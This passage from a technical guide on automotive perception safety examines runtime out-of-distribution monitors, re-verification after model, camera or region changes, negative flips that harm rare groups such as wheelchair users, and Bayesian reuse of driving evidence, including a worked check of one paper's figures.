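### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A fleet indicator comes too late to protect a pedestrian in front of the car. Many researchers therefore add out-of-distribution detection, a monitor that compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a simple runtime monitor on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges. It raises an alarm if any of these is outside the range it learned from the training images.

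| Images | Network makes an error | Monitor raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal test images | 20% | 19% |
| Medium random noise | 60% | 100% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% |

The monitor rejected every image with medium noise but treated frosted images much like normal ones, letting through 85% of the frosted images on which the network erred. Dario and colleagues also combined it with a check of the aircraft's position and a monitor of the network's internal values. On the normal images, the three together rejected about half of those on which the network erred, but also wrongly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

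More elaborate monitors also miss many unfamiliar images. In one task in *ICONIC-444* (2026), a set of industrial images for testing monitors, almonds are the familiar product. The monitor with the best average score, set to accept 95% of familiar images, also accepted 57.6% of the images of cigarette butts and 90.6% of those of wood pellets. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a test built from a well-known photo collection, the best of 21 monitors misjudged 64.4% of one kind of image when set to judge 95% of the other kind correctly. One network's error rate on this measure averaged 21.2% across other test sets but was 65.0% on this one. A monitor's published score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work on images from a customer's cars.

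Even a monitor that flagged every unfamiliar image would miss many failures, because detectors also fail on familiar images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured the share of people a detector found in the images a monitor accepted. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of people. With each of three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs, it found 65.1% to 65.5%. With a new monitor trained on examples of the detector's failures, it found 84.5%. But on unusual images, such as those showing drawings, tattoos or bad weather, the new monitor raised the average only from 29.1% to 34.2%.

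False alarms limit this approach as well. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a laser-scanner detector had missed an object ahead of the car. At its normal threshold, the monitor failed to flag about a third of the frames with a miss. When they lowered the threshold to catch 95% of them, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without a miss. Misses occurred in 15% of the test frames, so the alarm would sound in 79% of all frames, hardly ever letting the shuttle move, and fewer than one in five alarms would be correct.

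A monitor needs its own safety manual. Yatbaz and colleagues kept the detector's parameters fixed, so their results apply only to that detector. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor relies on a second large network, and they warn that changing this network could make the monitor worse. The integrator also has to know how quickly the monitor raises an alarm and how the vehicle should respond. If a monitor reads the detector's internal values, a bad image can disturb both at once. Dario and colleagues found that their monitor, which works this way, was much less effective on corrupted images.

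### A new model, a new sensor or a new region

Trapp notes that any change to a system calls for analyzing its effects and verifying the modified parts again, or the whole system if the integrity level requires it.

| Change | Examine again | May still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Miss rates, runs of misses, confidence scores, known failure modes, timing, and any monitor that reads the model's internal values | The hazard analysis, the limits set by the brakes, and test recordings that the supplier hasn't used for training |
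| New camera | Mounting, image settings, distance estimates, all results measured on images, monitors, and causes of failure shared with other sensors | The hazard analysis and the labelling rules |
| New region | The mix of conditions, clothing, animals, road markings and traffic rules, the exposure ratings behind the ASIL, and the indicators' thresholds | Timing, hardware failure rates in a similar climate, and tests of the interfaces |

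Some effects of a change are easy to overlook. If the old camera took 20 images per second and the new one takes 30, ten missed frames last a third of a second instead of half a second. The carmaker then has to look at runs of 15 missed frames to cover the same half second. A new region may change the required integrity level even if the software stays the same, as in the example where roads beside motorways raised the level from QM to ASIL A.

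The old recordings are most useful after the model changes, because the integrator can run both versions on them and compare the results for each pedestrian.

### A better average and a worse rare case

Suppose a test contains 20,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 use wheelchairs.

| | Old version misses | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Other pedestrians (19,800) | 792 | 594 |
| Wheelchair users (200) | 10 | 40 |
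| All pedestrians | 802, or 4.0% | 634, or 3.2% |

The new version is better on average but four times as bad for wheelchair users. This can happen because training usually reduces the total error over all images, so a small gain on 19,800 people outweighs a large loss on 200. The new version uses the same internal numbers for both groups, so changing them to improve results for one group can worsen results for the other.

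*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. According to the paper, a slight shift in the boundary between a model's categories can reverse even an answer that was confident and correct. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which concerns language models, measures the problem with the negative flip rate:

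$$\mathrm{NFR} = P(\text{new version wrong} \mid \text{old version right}).$$

If the new detector finds 300 pedestrians that the old one missed, and misses 132 that the old one found, the average improves as in the table. The negative flip rate is 132 out of 19,198, or 0.7%. The integrator should look at those 132 pedestrians individually, since at least 30 of them use wheelchairs.

Yatbaz and colleagues measured a similar effect in their monitors. They trained two versions in the same way, one that looked at a single frame and one that looked at four. At the same threshold, the four-frame version judged about 63% of frames correctly, compared with 56% for the single-frame version. However, it caught only 66% of the frames with a missed object, compared with 74%, and those frames were the rarer ones and the ones that mattered. The drop is smaller than the variation between training runs,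 and a lower threshold could reverse it. Even so, a carmaker that installed the four-frame version for its higher overall accuracy and left the threshold unchanged might have caught fewer failures.

### Reusing experience after a change

When a vehicle's operating context changes, testing everything again is expensive, but ignoring years of safe driving seems wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes reusing the earlier evidence to reduce retesting. It does this with Bayesian inference, which updates an initial belief using evidence. The paper's example is an automated vehicle that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer in the same city.

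Let $X_A$ be the unknown probability that the vehicle fails in a random winter scenario, and $X_B$ the same for summer. The assessor doesn't have to state a complete initial belief about them, only three parts of it:

$$P(X_A \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(X_B \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(X_B \le X_A) = \phi.$$

The first two give the confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is below a small value $\varepsilon$ in each season. The third gives the confidence $\phi$ that summer is no worse than winter. Many initial beliefs $F$ satisfy all three. After $n_A$ winter and $n_B$ summer scenarios without a failure, the method calculates the confidence that $X_B$ is at most an acceptable value $p_r$ and takes the lowest result that any of these beliefs allows:

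$$C = \inf_F \frac{\int_{x_B \le p_r} (1-x_A)^{n_A}(1-x_B)^{n_B}\,dF}{\int (1-x_A)^{n_A}(1-x_B)^{n_B}\,dF}.$$

The example uses $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, $p_r = 10^{-3}$, $\theta = 0.8$ and $\phi = 0.9$. The value of $\phi$ reflects a drop in difficult scenarios from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. With 200 summer scenarios, the reported confidence rises from 84.4% without winter experience to about 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

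They omit the proof, and the published figures don't seem to follow from the conditions as printed. The following belief meets all three conditions.

| Probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Just over 0.001 |
| 0.1 | Just over 0.001 | Just over 0.001 |

Putting it into the formula gives 82.7% without winter experience and 84.7% with 1,000 winter scenarios. Since $C$ is supposed to be the lowest possible value, it can't be higher than these. Perhaps the calculation used a further condition that the short paper leaves out. An integrator should ask for the full derivation before replacing any tests based on the 120.

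The choice of $\phi$ also needs care. To argue that summer is safer because it has fewer difficult scenarios, the assessor must know which scenarios are difficult for this vehicle, and a detector that copes with rain may have trouble with low sun. The formula applies only to failure-free experience, so a single failure in winter or summer requires a different calculation. Most importantly for a bought component, the method assumes that the vehicle stays the same. It could help with a new season or perhaps a new city, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so a carmaker can't use it to carry experience over to a retrained detector.
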